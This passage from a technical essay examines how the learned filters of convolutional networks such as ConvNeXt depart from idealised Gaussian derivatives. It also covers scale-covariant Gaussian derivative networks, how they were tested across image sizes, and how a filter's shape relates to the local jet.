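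Such filters would be a much better control than independent random weights, because they share the idealised filters' central concentration and smoothness. An experimenter could freeze these control filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny and train the other weights exactly as Lindeberg and colleagues did. If accuracy stayed close to 82.5 per cent, these two properties would be enough to explain the idealised filters' success. If it fell by several points, the filters' particular shapes would matter, and the next comparison should be with eight Gabor functions.

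## Where learned filters depart from the theory

After retraining, a ConvNeXt works almost as well with eight idealised filters as with its own, but the learned filters differ from the idealised ones, mostly in consistent ways. Some differences come from the pixel grid or from the method that produced the eight master key filters. Others suggest that a filter does something other than take a derivative.

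### Off-centre filters

A centred first derivative has weights of equal size on both sides, so their average position, ignoring signs, is the central pixel. Lindeberg and colleagues calculated this position for each master key filter. Filters 5 to 8 are within 0.1 pixel of the centre, both horizontally and vertically. Filters 1 to 4 are off-centre by 0.56 to 0.69 pixel, each in a different direction.

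The one-sided differences that model these four filters are off-centre by exactly half a pixel. Lindeberg and colleagues also suggest that a network might learn such filters because they can be combined to give both first and second derivatives. Let δ₊ be the right neighbour minus the central pixel, and δ₋ the central pixel minus the left neighbour. The average of δ₊ and δ₋ is a centred first difference, and δ₊ − δ₋ is a centred second difference. For three pixels with brightness 1, 4 and 9, the values of x² at x = 1, 2 and 3, δ₊ is 5 and δ₋ is 3. Their average is 4 and their difference is 2, which are the first and second derivatives of x² at x = 2. If a network combines one-sided filters this way, that would explain why none of the eight filters is a plain second derivative.

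However, the network never applies both δ₊ and δ₋ to the same channel, and subtracting δ₋ of one channel from δ₊ of another gives a second difference only if both channels have the same content. Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their argument only to the population of filters as a whole. Measuring the correlation between channels that have opposite one-sided filters would show whether the network could combine them into second differences.

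The published weights suggest that at least one of the filters, Filter 1, mainly shifts its channel by one pixel rather than computing a one-sided difference. In the version Babaiee and colleagues print, the largest weight is 0.94, one pixel below the centre, while the central weight is only −0.23. In a one-sided difference, the two would be equal and opposite. Filter 1 has a correlation of about 0.95 with a filter that copies the pixel below, compared with 0.84 with the idealised difference. The shift could be useful because it lets the pointwise layer combine neighbouring pixels from different channels.

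Filter 2 is closer to a true difference. Its two main weights are 0.85 and −0.46, and subtracting one pixel from the other matches it better than copying a pixel does (0.93 against 0.86). The unequal weights also help explain why the offsets exceed half a pixel, since a pure shift would have an offset of 1.

Padding can push weights off-centre too. Convolutional layers often surround their input with zeros. When a 3×3 filter moves two pixels at a time across an image 224 pixels wide, it reaches the zeros at the left and top but never those at the right and bottom. *Mind the Pad* (2020) traces lopsided average filters in ResNets to this imbalance and shows that other kinds of padding remove it. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged all the filters in each layer of several networks. The averages in inner layers tended to become symmetric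 during training, even though individual filters were directional. In ResNet-18, symmetry dropped sharply mainly in layers that skip pixels.

Uneven padding is an unlikely cause of the offsets in ConvNeXt. Its depthwise filters don't skip pixels, because separate layers reduce the resolution. Uneven padding would also push filters in the same direction, but Filters 1 to 4 point in four directions and match similar numbers of learned filters (132 to 211 each).

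### Pixel axes and the missing mixed derivative

Filters 1 to 6 are closely aligned with the pixel grid. Lindeberg and colleagues tested each filter on a brightness ramp along its main direction and on a second ramp at right angles to the first. For four of the filters, the response to the second ramp was at most about 5 per cent of the response to the first, equivalent to a tilt of 3 degrees or less. It was 12 per cent for Filter 3 and 29 per cent for Filter 2, equivalent to tilts of about 7 and 16 degrees. They suggest that irregular weights near the border may contribute to the larger tilts.

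Alignment with the axes does not contradict the theory, because weighted sums of a horizontal and a vertical first derivative give the first derivative in any direction. A second derivative in direction φ needs three terms:

∂_φφ = cos²φ ∂_xx + 2 cos φ sin φ ∂_xy + sin²φ ∂_yy

None of the eight filters computes the mixed derivative, which differentiates once horizontally and once vertically. It is the middle term in the formula for the second derivative in an arbitrary direction. At 45 degrees, its coefficient is 1, while those of the horizontal and vertical second derivatives are ½. Without the mixed derivative, second derivatives respond equally to a diagonal line and its mirror image. Lindeberg and colleagues propose testing a ninth filter, with weights of ±¼ at the corners of a 3×3 square before blurring.

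A deep network may not need a mixed-derivative filter, because one block can take a horizontal difference and a later block can take a vertical difference of the result. Together these give a mixed derivative, apart from the effect of the nonlinear steps in between. Some learned filters may still have this shape even though it is absent from the master key filters. The search kept only the eight patterns that contributed most to accuracy, so it could have discarded a useful but rare one. Correlating all 6,624 learned filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with the proposed ninth filter would show whether any of them has this shape.

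Gaussian derivative networks can combine several derivatives of the same channel, and training them does not favour pure derivatives even when these are readily available. In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, the learned filters look most like single directional derivatives in the lowest layers of a network limited to derivatives up to second order. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* adds the plain blur to the building blocks. The learned filters are then much more varied than single derivatives, and their weights do not always sum to zero.

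The theory also does not explain an imbalance between the two axes. When Lindeberg and colleagues matched each learned filter to its closest idealised type, 705 matched the centred vertical difference and only 154 the centred horizontal one. This may be because the sky is usually above the ground in photographs, whereas a scene is about as likely as its mirror image, so only the differences between left and right cancel over many photographs. The two idealised filters also have slightly different scales, which may also affect the counts. If the orientation of the photographs causes the imbalance, training on photographs rotated by 90 degrees should reverse it.

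### Weights far from the centre

At the small scales of the eight filters, an idealised Gaussian derivative is almost zero near the border of a 7×7 grid, but the learned filters have larger weights there. Lindeberg and colleagues call these weights spurious.

Some of the outer weights come from the extraction method. Babaiee and colleagues subtracted the mean from each filter. If a filter has one large weight and is otherwise zero, this leaves a background of about −0.02, and most of Filter 1's outer weights are between −0.01 and −0.03. The subtraction also explains why Filter 8's weights sum to zero, although a blur's weights should sum to 1. But Filter 1's background is not completely flat, with a weight of 0.09 at the bottom edge, three pixels from the centre.

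Estimates of scale depend heavily on how researchers treat the outer weights. The spatial spread of Filter 8 implies a σ of 1.54 pixels with the background included and 0.83 after subtracting a constant. Lindeberg and colleagues suppress the outer weights with a window, and their best method then gives about 0.61. The window has the shape of the idealised filter at σ = 1, a value they chose by looking at the filters. The estimate therefore depends partly on assuming the model, and the window would suppress a real but weak surround along with the noise.

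A simple test would be to replace all the weights outside the central 3×3 pixels of each trained filter with their average, then measure the network's accuracy without retraining. A large drop would show that the irregular outer weights contribute to its accuracy.

### Scales near the limit of the grid

The table gives the range of horizontal and vertical scales from the six fitting methods that Lindeberg and colleagues tried, and the average scales when these were learned during training.

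| Filter | Fitted σ | Trained σ, horizontal and vertical | Learned filters of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one-sided vertical difference | 0.36–0.72 | 0.51, 0.54 | 164 |
| 2, one-sided horizontal difference | 0.45–0.64 | 0.54, 0.54 | 132 |
| 3, one-sided vertical difference | 0.48–0.70 | 0.52, 0.55 | 211 |
| 4, one-sided horizontal difference | 0–0.76 | 0.53, 0.55 | 167 |
| 5, centred horizontal difference | 0.80–1.39 | 0.63, 0.68 | 154 |
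| 6, centred vertical difference | 0.77–1.17 | 0.66, 0.62 | 705 |
| 7, sharpening | 0.65–0.68 | 0.59, 0.59 | 915 |
| 8, blurring | 0.55–0.64 | 0.78, 0.82 | 4,176 |

The fitted scales of the first six filters vary considerably with the fitting method. For Filter 4, minimising squared differences gives a vertical scale of zero, meaning no vertical blur, while matching spatial spread gives 0.46. Lindeberg and colleagues attribute this variation to mismatches between the formulas and the learned filters. If a formula fitted perfectly, every consistent method would give the same scale.

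The fitted scales of the blurring filter, by far the most common type, agree well, but at σ = 0.61 it hardly blurs. In one dimension, the discrete analogue of the Gaussian kernel gives the central pixel a weight of

T(0; s) = e⁻ˢ I₀(s) = 0.689 × 1.035 = 0.713, with s = 0.61² = 0.372

In two dimensions, the central pixel has 0.713² = 0.51 of the total weight. The four nearest neighbours together have 37 per cent, the four diagonal neighbours 7 per cent and all other pixels 5 per cent. Even the finest possible stripes, alternating from one pixel to the next, keep 48 per cent of their contrast.

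At such small scales, "Gaussian" can also refer to noticeably different filters. Lindeberg (2024), in *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretisations*, compares several ways of putting the continuous formulas on a grid. One samples the Gaussian at each pixel and rescales the weights to sum to 1, and another averages the Gaussian over the area of each pixel. The table compares the central weights of the resulting two-dimensional filters:

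| Version of the Gaussian | σ = 0.61 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete analogue | 0.51 | 0.043 |
| Sampled and rescaled | 0.43 | 0.040 |
| Averaged over each pixel | 0.35 | 0.039 |

According to Lindeberg, a traditional rule in computer vision is to avoid scales below about 0.7 or 1 pixel. The discrete theory still applies at σ = 0.61, because its kernel satisfies the semi-group property and non-enhancement at any scale, but learned filters provide little evidence for or against it at that scale. In one dimension, the central three pixels hold 97 per cent of the kernel's weight, so almost any symmetric three-pixel blur with the right central weight would look the same. The kernel's distinctive shape appears only farther out, where the weights are small. In two dimensions, the weight two pixels to the side of the centre should be 1.7 per cent of the central weight, which is about the size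 of the irregularities in the learned filters' outer weights.

First derivatives have a similar problem. Subtracting a pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour gives a filter with a spread of 1 pixel before any blurring, while the continuous first derivative of a Gaussian with σ = 0.5 pixels has a spread of only 0.71 pixels. At fine scales, the discrete filter's shape therefore comes mostly from the subtraction, not the blur.

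The network also does not depend on one precise amount of blur. When the scales were learned in training, Filters 5 and 6 ended up with average scales of about 0.65, well below most of the fitted values, yet accuracy hardly changed. The scale of Filter 8 varied widely between copies, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. These scales are not exactly comparable with the fitted ones because this version used a sampled kernel.

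The many blurring filters might mean that networks need Gaussian smoothing, or that many channels have little use for spatial filtering. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found that the deepest 3×3 filters of ordinary networks mostly resemble Gaussian blurs, and they treated this lack of variety as a sign of lower quality. They found more varied filters in the same layers of networks trained to resist deliberately altered images.

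### Colour and the choice of learning rule

The theory does not specify how first-layer filters combine colours, but a single Gaussian derivative can describe a colour filter only if the filter's red, green and blue grids have the same spatial shape, each multiplied by its own constant. A single derivative cannot describe a filter whose red grid is a blob and whose green grid is an edge.

The colours a network compares depend on its architecture, data and task. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) studied units that one colour excites and another inhibits. These units appeared only through training, and their preferred colours matched the extremes of the colour space used for the input images. Networks trained to recognise digits had fewer of these units.

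The number of channels can also affect the spatial shapes of filters. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) builds on earlier work with greyscale images, where a narrow second layer led to round centre-surround filters in the early layers and oriented edge filters later. With a wider second layer, the early filters became more selective for orientation. Layer width, which is not part of the axioms, can therefore affect whether early filters resemble a Laplacian or a first derivative.

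Some trained first layers show little resemblance to either Gaussian derivatives or Gabor functions. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained small networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with backpropagation and three alternatives intended to be more like learning in the brain. An untrained network served as a control. In all five cases, the first-layer filters looked like patches of contrasting colours, not oriented stripes. Leutenegger also divided the strength of each filter's strongest frequency by its average strength over all frequencies, as a rough measure of how Gabor-like it was:

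| Learning rule | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which uses the timing of simulated nerve impulses | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| Predictive coding, which reduces prediction errors within the network | 1.73 | 0.45 |
| No training | 1.73 | 0.45 |

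No learning rule produced clearly more Gabor-like filters than random initialisation, because the differences were small compared with the variation between filters. Yet the network trained with backpropagation classified 75 per cent of the test images correctly, so useful first-layer filters do not have to look like textbook edge detectors.

The result does not show that training left the first layer unchanged. The score measures only how strong each frequency is, so a localised edge and a scrambled pattern can get the same score. The networks were also small, so the result may not hold for large networks trained on detailed photographs. Leutenegger has since reported that the paper's main result, a comparison with brain recordings, depends on how the data are analysed, but did not retest the filter analysis. Chowers and Weiss, who measured whole filter banks, found that training on CIFAR-10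 reliably produced a profile unlike that of random weights.

### Filter size and stride

AlexNet's 11×11 filters move four pixels at a time (a stride of 4). *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) found that these filters mixed very high and very low frequencies, with little in between. The second layer also showed aliasing, in which fine detail appears as a false coarse pattern. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels appear to repeat every 20 when sampled at every fourth pixel. Reducing the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2 preserved more information and improved accuracy.

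A bank with few middle-frequency filters could still show the peak in sensitivity that Chowers and Weiss found at those frequencies, if those few filters are strong. The 2013 judgement that there was a shortage came from looking at individual filters, while the energy profile averages over the whole bank.

Scale-space theory avoids aliasing by blurring the image before reducing its resolution. With a stride of 4, a Gaussian with σ = 4 would remove almost all the detail too fine for the new grid. An 11×11 filter extends just 5 pixels from its centre, or 1.25σ, so it would cut off much of that Gaussian. More generally, according to *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), a good low-pass filter, which removes only fine detail, has to be much larger than the filters in most modern networks. Several small filters in succession can approximate a larger one,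 but they help only if they come before the layer that skips pixels. The choice of filter size and stride therefore makes some departures from the theory unavoidable.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images that have been altered slightly to make it fail. It changes the first layer even when the architecture and the original photographs stay the same. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found that adversarially trained AlexNet had smoother and less varied filters, and edge detectors that were often black and white instead of colourful. They measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average across convolutional layers from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but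 raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. Total variation also falls when all the weights shrink, so it does not measure shape alone.

Adversarial training also produced smoother first-layer filters in other comparisons. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a clearer effect at 5×5 than at 3×3. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) finds smoother 3×3 filters with similar weights in all three colour channels. It also reports less high-frequency content, but its analysis treats the 27 weights of each filter as a single row, so some of those high frequencies are differences between colour channels rather than between pixels.

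Gavrikov and Keuper found a different change when they compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained versions of the same architectures. In almost all the robust networks, many of the 3×3 first-layer filters added up the colour channels at each pixel without comparing neighbouring pixels. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the next step, which replaces negative values with zero, removes small alterations to the image. In scale-space terms, such a filter is a Gaussian with σ = 0, whereas AlexNet's smoother filters seem to correspond to more blurring. Differences in filter size or in the attacks used for training could explain the contrast.

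A defender of scale-space theory could argue that robust networks are closer to a general-purpose visual system, since images are often blurred to suppress noise. If so, Gaussian derivatives should fit AlexNet's robust filters better than its ordinary ones. Fitting the same small set of derivatives to both would test this, provided the comparison also included equally smooth filters of other shapes.

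## Whether networks have the scale covariance that the theory assumes

Even if every learned filter were a perfect Gaussian derivative, a network could still respond differently to the same object shown at twice the size. Scale covariance depends on which scales the filters have and how the network combines their responses.

The enlarged lamp post needed a filter with σ = 8 to give the response that σ = 4 gave in the original photograph. In a deep network, the weights that combine filter responses must also match across scales. Suppose a unit adds 0.8 times an edge response and 0.6 times a bar response, both at σ = 4. If these responses are 1 and 0.5 at some point, the unit's output is 1.1. After a twofold enlargement, the filters with σ = 8 again give 1 and 0.5 at the corresponding point. But if the network has learned different weights for them, say 0.3 and 0.9, the output is 0.75, and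 every later layer receives a different input. Covariance requires a second unit that applies the weights 0.8 and 0.6 at σ = 8, and a similar match in every later layer.

ConvNeXt has part of what scale covariance requires, because similar filters occur at several sizes. Its filters are mostly very fine relative to the grid they work on, but the grid becomes coarser with depth. One grid step equals 4 image pixels in the first stage and 8, 16 and 32 in the later ones, so a blur with σ = 0.61 steps corresponds to about 2.4, 4.9, 9.8 and 19.5 image pixels. However, the second stage filters the first stage's output rather than the image, and it mixes channels with its own weights. Nothing in the architecture makes the second stage treat a large object as the first stage treats a small one.

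### Gaussian derivative networks

Some networks share weights across scales by design. They developed from earlier networks with "structured receptive fields", which Jacobsen and colleagues introduced in 2016. In those networks, each filter is a weighted sum of Gaussian derivatives, and training sets only the weights. Pintea and colleagues later trained the scales as well. Neither group explicitly aimed at scale covariance. *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Lindeberg, 2022) uses the same kind of filter in a provably scale-covariant architecture.

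Let L be the layer's input after Gaussian blurring with scale σ, and let subscripts denote derivatives. For each pair of input and output channels, the layer computes

J = C₀ + σ(C_x L_x + C_y L_y) + ½σ²(C_xx L_xx + 2C_xy L_xy + C_yy L_yy)

Training sets the six coefficients C. The factors σ and σ² make the derivatives scale-normalised. A filter with σ = 8 covers dozens of pixels in each direction but has no more coefficients than one with σ = 1, so the networks can be small. Lindeberg's first network has 15,864 parameters.

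The layer adds up the results for all input channels and replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with a larger σ. In layer k, the scale is

σ_k = σ₀ · r^(k−1)

where σ₀ is the scale of the first layer and r is a fixed ratio. Later layers can therefore take in larger areas without skipping pixels. Lindeberg's network for handwritten digits has six layers and r = 1.25. Its last layer produces one feature map per digit, and the value at the centre of each map is the score for that digit. With σ₀ = 0.9, the network classified 99.43 per cent of the test digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, correctly.

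To handle different sizes, Lindeberg runs several copies of this network in parallel on the same image. Each copy, called a scale channel, has its own σ₀, but all copies share the same coefficients. Two of them might have these scales:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ in the channel with σ₀ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 3.05 |
| σ in the channel with σ₀ = 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.91 | 4.88 | 6.10 |

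Every filter in the second channel is twice as wide as its counterpart in the first. Finally, the network pools the scores for each class over the scale channels, for example by taking the highest.

### How covariance passes from layer to layer

Let f′ be the image f enlarged by a factor S, so that f′(Sx) = f(x). Scale-normalised derivatives of the two images agree at corresponding points when the scale also grows by S, as the derivation from the axioms showed. Both channels add these derivatives with the same coefficients, so the outputs of their first layers agree too:

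F′₁(Sx; Sσ₁) = F₁(x; σ₁)

Replacing negative values with zero acts on each point separately, so it preserves this equality. The second layer's input is therefore an enlarged copy of its counterpart for f, and the same argument applies to every later layer. The channel that starts at Sσ₀ thus produces the same score for the enlarged image as the channel that starts at σ₀ produces for the original. Enlargement only moves the scores to other scale channels. With an unlimited range of channels, the highest score stays the same, so the classification is scale-invariant.

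This proof allows the ratio between scales to vary from layer to layer, as long as every scale in one channel is S times its counterpart in the other. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* extends the proof to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. As with a single layer, the filters can have any shape. Gaussian derivatives are easy to stretch to every scale because a formula defines them, whereas there is no obvious way to enlarge a 3×3 array of weights by a factor of 1.4.

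Real networks have a limited number of channels, usually spaced by a factor of √2. Even for ideal continuous images, the match is then exact only if S is a power of √2. The earlier example of a round blob shows how much is lost in between. A Laplacian filter gives the blob a response of 0.5 when their scales match. If the blob's size lies midway between two channels, the nearest filters give a slightly weaker response:

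| Ratio between neighbouring channels | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.444 | 0.485 | 0.496 |

Accuracy follows a similar pattern. Lindeberg reports that in a related type of network, reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.41 improved accuracy substantially, but reducing it further to 1.19 helped very little.

The limited range of scales is a bigger problem. If the coarsest channel has σ₀ = 8, a digit that suits the channel with σ₀ = 4 has no matching channel after a fourfold enlargement. Shrinking an image can also bring a misleading response into the range from a coarser scale, and this response may be the highest. Lindeberg's remedy is to add channels on either side of the scales that the training images need, so that the network can learn to keep such responses low.

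Image borders and the pixel grid also limit scale covariance. Enlarging a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image eightfold would make it 224 pixels wide, twice the width of Lindeberg's test images, so parts of the digit would fall outside the image. When an object shrinks, it loses detail that no filter can recover. The finest filters also cannot shrink with it, because a centred difference always compares pixels two steps apart.

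### Training at one size and testing at others

Lindeberg tested the architecture by training it on 50,000 digits of a single size and testing it on digits from half to eight times the original size. The network had eight scale channels, with σ₀ from 0.71 to 8. Accuracy was about 98 to 99 per cent for test sizes between 1 and 4, whether the training size was 1, 2 or 4. It fell towards sizes ½ and 8, where the pixel grid and the image borders interfere.

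Lindeberg also trained a network with only one scale channel. Its accuracy was very poor at sizes far from the training size, even though all its filters were sums of Gaussian derivatives. This is direct evidence that filter shape alone does not make a network generalise across sizes.

Andrzej Perzanowski and Lindeberg ran similar tests on harder images, using networks with six layers in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* and 18 layers in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*. They trained the networks on images at the original size and tested them on copies from half to double that size. The images included greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST and photographs of animals and vehicles from STL-10, which are larger than those in CIFAR-10.

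| Network and images | Accuracy at training size | Loss at half size | Loss at double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, Fashion-MNIST | about 93% | 4–7 points | almost none |
| Six layers, CIFAR-10 | 85–86% | 8–10 points | 7–9 points |
| 18 layers, STL-10 | 88.2–89.5% | up to 9–11.5 points | none or slight |

At the training size, the 18-layer network reached 94.3 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 92.2 to 92.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on how it pooled over the scale channels. On CIFAR-10, it beat the six-layer network by up to 12 percentage points on enlarged images and up to 8.5 on reduced ones. The covariance proof applies equally to both networks, so it does not predict how accurate a network will be at a new size.

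Fashion-MNIST is the cleanest of these tests, because garments of the same class have nearly the same size. The training images in CIFAR-10 and STL-10 already include some small and large examples of the objects.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg also recorded which scale channels contributed most to each classification. The scale of these channels rose roughly in proportion to the size of the test images, as the proof predicts. The networks are therefore unlikely to have succeeded only by finding a feature that does not depend on size. On STL-10, the network relied on somewhat finer channels, probably because it could use the strongest response anywhere in the image and often responded to small parts of objects.

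Covariance also did not determine which filters worked best. Networks with and without the plain blur L in the later layers are equally covariant in theory. Adding L raised accuracy on STL-10 by about 3 points at the training size and 6 points at double size. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on small images.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg report that ordinary networks typically fail when the test size differs from the training size. When the sizes match, restricting the filters to Gaussian derivatives reduces accuracy only slightly. On the standard version of STL-10, a Gaussian derivative network with one scale channel and 2.1 million parameters reached 89.4 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for an ordinary wide residual network with 11 million. Without label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident answers, the smaller network reached 88.1 per cent, slightly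 below the ordinary one. SESN, another scale-covariant design, had the highest accuracy at 91.5 per cent, also with 11 million parameters.

Other networks with built-in scale covariance do not always generalise well to new sizes. One of them, DISCO, was nearly 4 points more accurate than the 18-layer network at the training size on CIFAR-10, with about five times as many parameters, but it fell behind once the size changed by a factor of about 1.4. DISCO also did worse at new sizes on STL-10, but the test images there were twice as wide as the training images. Cropping them to the training width raised DISCO's accuracy by about 6 points even for objects at their original size, so part of its disadvantage was unrelated to scale.

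A test with traffic signs and aerial photographs used only 25 objects per class, each at many sizes. The networks trained on small, medium or large objects and then classified all sizes. Accuracy varied less with size in the Gaussian derivative networks than in SESN, DISCO and a third design, PixelPool. But a different group ran the experiments on the other three, so differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

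### The scales that training chooses

In most of these networks, the designers fix all the scales in advance. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also let training adjust the scale of each layer, using six-layer networks with a single scale channel. On CIFAR-10, the scales started at 1 pixel and grew by a factor of 1.4 per layer. In one version of the network, the learned scales mostly followed the curve ½ · 1.7^(k−1):

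| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scale | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.74 | 3.84 | 5.38 |
| Curve fitted to the learned scales | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 2.46 | 4.18 | 7.10 |

Learning the scales raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.9 to 87.7 per cent and made no real difference on Fashion-MNIST, so a fixed ratio between the layers' scales is a reasonable choice. But the experiment does not show that training would find such a ratio on its own, because the scales already had a fixed ratio when training began. When the network used batch normalisation to standardise the outputs of its last layer, the last scale dropped instead of continuing to grow.

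Growth in scale from layer to layer is different from scale covariance. Each layer in these networks has only one scale and its own coefficients, so there is no second channel to match an enlarged image.

The preference for fine scales in the first layer works against covariance. With fixed scales, reducing σ₀ from 1 to ½ raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.4 to 86.7 per cent. When an image is shrunk to half size, a filter with σ = ½ needs a counterpart with σ = ¼. At that scale, the one-dimensional discrete Gaussian has 94 per cent of its weight on the central pixel, so it hardly blurs. Training for accuracy at one size can therefore favour filters at scales where the pixel grid makes covariance hard to achieve.

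### Do ordinary networks become scale-covariant?

The success of Gaussian derivative networks shows that Gaussian derivatives are a sufficient basis for a scale-covariant classifier. But the designers imposed the shared coefficients, so we can't conclude that training finds scale covariance. Training ordinary networks on objects of one size and testing them on another isn't a fair test either, because such training does not reward treating sizes alike. ImageNet photographs show objects at many sizes, so the relevant question is what ordinary networks learn from images like these.

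One way to measure a learned symmetry is the Lie derivative. Let T_t be a transformation of the image by an amount t, such as a shift by t pixels, and let φ be the network or one of its layers. The Lie derivative is

d/dt [T₋ₜ φ(T_t f)] at t = 0

where T₋ₜ reverses the transformation in the output. If φ is exactly covariant, the two transformations cancel and the derivative is zero. Class scores have no position to shift back, so for them the measure is simply how fast the scores change as the image moves.

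*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) applies this measure to hundreds of trained image models. Models with better translation covariance tended to generalise better. Vision transformers, which do not have this symmetry built in, could be more covariant after training than convolutional networks. Training can therefore produce a symmetry that the architecture does not impose.

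This makes learned scale covariance more plausible but is not evidence for it. A shifted object still fits the same filters, while an enlarged one needs wider filters and matching weights in later layers. The Lie derivative describes only very small changes. For a blob that exactly matches a Laplacian filter, the response at the centre is at its peak, so its derivative with respect to the blob's size is zero. Yet the response falls from 0.50 to 0.32 when the blob doubles in size. A test of scale covariance therefore has to include large changes in size.

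Lindeberg accepts that an ordinary network could learn to handle moderate changes of size from varied training images. He expects this to be impossible or very inefficient over a wide range of sizes, because one network would have to represent many fine and many coarse structures separately. This argument is reasonable, but it is not experimental evidence. High accuracy at every size would not show that a network is scale covariant either, because it requires only the final answer to be invariant.

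A more direct test would compare a trained ConvNeXt's responses to photographs with its responses to enlarged copies. For each layer, researchers could fit a linear map that predicts the responses to the enlarged copy from the responses to the original at corresponding points, then test the map on new photographs. If the layer is scale-covariant, one map should work for all photographs, and the map for a twofold enlargement should equal the map for a 1.41-fold enlargement applied twice. Running the same test on an untrained ConvNeXt would show how much of this agreement comes from the architecture alone, and running it on a Gaussian derivative network would show how much is achievable on a pixel grid.

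## What a filter's shape tells us about the feature it computes

Two units in a network can have filters of exactly the same shape, yet one may mark the left edges of bright bars while the other marks where a dog's fur begins. Spatial shape is therefore only part of what a feature means. A good argument for using Gaussian derivatives in the first layer is that a fixed set of them can describe shape precisely, and that a partial description is still useful if its predictions are correct.

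### The jet: a local description of the image

A well-fitted first-layer filter has a short description consisting of an order, a direction and a scale. Its response at one point says little about the image, but the responses of several filters at that point say much more. *Local Jet Pattern* (2017), a method for classifying textures, collects the responses to all Gaussian derivatives up to order k in a vector called the local jet. The vector has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 entries, so for k = 2 there are six:

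(L, L_x, L_y, L_xx, L_xy, L_yy)

These are the numbers that a Taylor series needs to approximate the blurred image near the point. At a position u pixels to the right and v pixels up, the brightness is approximately

L + u L_x + v L_y + ½ (u² L_xx + 2uv L_xy + v² L_yy)

Suppose the six responses are 30, 4, 0, −2, 0 and 0. The series then gives a brightness of 25 one pixel to the left, 33 one pixel to the right and 34 two pixels to the right, where it peaks. The brightness does not change vertically. The jet therefore describes a bright vertical bar centred two pixels to the right. This description applies to the blurred image, and it becomes unreliable at distances well beyond σ.

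*Deep Continuous Networks* (2024) uses the same expansion to justify building filters from weighted sums of Gaussian derivatives. We can tell from the weights how a filter's output depends on the jet. A filter that adds twice the first horizontal derivative to the second has a response of 2 · 4 − 2 = 6 in the example. A plain ramp with a slope of 3 would also give 6, so we need the responses of other filters to tell a ramp from the side of a bar.

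Describing a filter as a weighted sum of Gaussian derivatives can take far fewer numbers than listing its pixel values. *Resolution learning in deep convolutional networks using scale-space theory* (2021) fits an 11×11 colour patch with derivatives up to third order at σ = 5, which replaces 363 pixel values with 30 coefficients, ten for each colour. But *Structured Receptive Fields in CNNs* (2016) notes that the full set of derivatives is complete, meaning it can represent any filter, so the description helps a reader only when a few terms dominate.

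How we describe a filter also depends on where we place its centre. For the brightness values x², the one-sided difference between x = 2 and x = 3 is 9 − 4 = 5. This equals the first derivative at x = 2 plus half the second, 4 + 1, but it is also just the first derivative at x = 2.5. The off-centre master key filters have a short description only if we let the centre move by half a pixel.

### From a fitted filter to a predicted response

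Filter 5, the centred horizontal difference among the master key filters, is an example of how a reading leads to predictions. In the ramp tests by Lindeberg and colleagues, its response was 7.750 to the horizontal ramp and −0.063 to the vertical one. From the ratio of these responses, the direction of differentiation is within half a degree of horizontal. Matching spatial spread gave scales of 1.107 pixels horizontally and 0.945 vertically. The reading is therefore a first horizontal derivative at a scale of about one pixel.

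Suppose a network applied this filter directly to a greyscale photograph containing a vertical edge of height 1, with the last dark pixel at n = 0 and the first bright one at n = 1. If the idealised filter ends three pixels from its centre, its response near the edge is

R(n) = ½ [T(n) + T(n − 1) − T(3) − T(4)]

where T is the one-dimensional discrete analogue of the Gaussian kernel. With σ = 1.107, the response is 0.31 at the two pixels beside the edge and falls off on both sides. Another fitting method gave a single scale of 1.387 for the same filter, which predicts a slower decline:

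| Distance from the pixels beside the edge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak response, σ = 1.107 | 100% | 43% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of the peak response, σ = 1.387 | 100% | 55% | 17% | 0% |

Applying the 49 learned weights to such an edge would show which scale describes the filter better. The small response to the vertical ramp is evidence for the reading, because it could have turned out differently. Two other correct predictions do not test the reading. The filter does not respond to uniform brightness because Babaiee and colleagues had already made the weights sum to zero, and its response to the horizontal ramp is 1 because the normalisation guarantees it.

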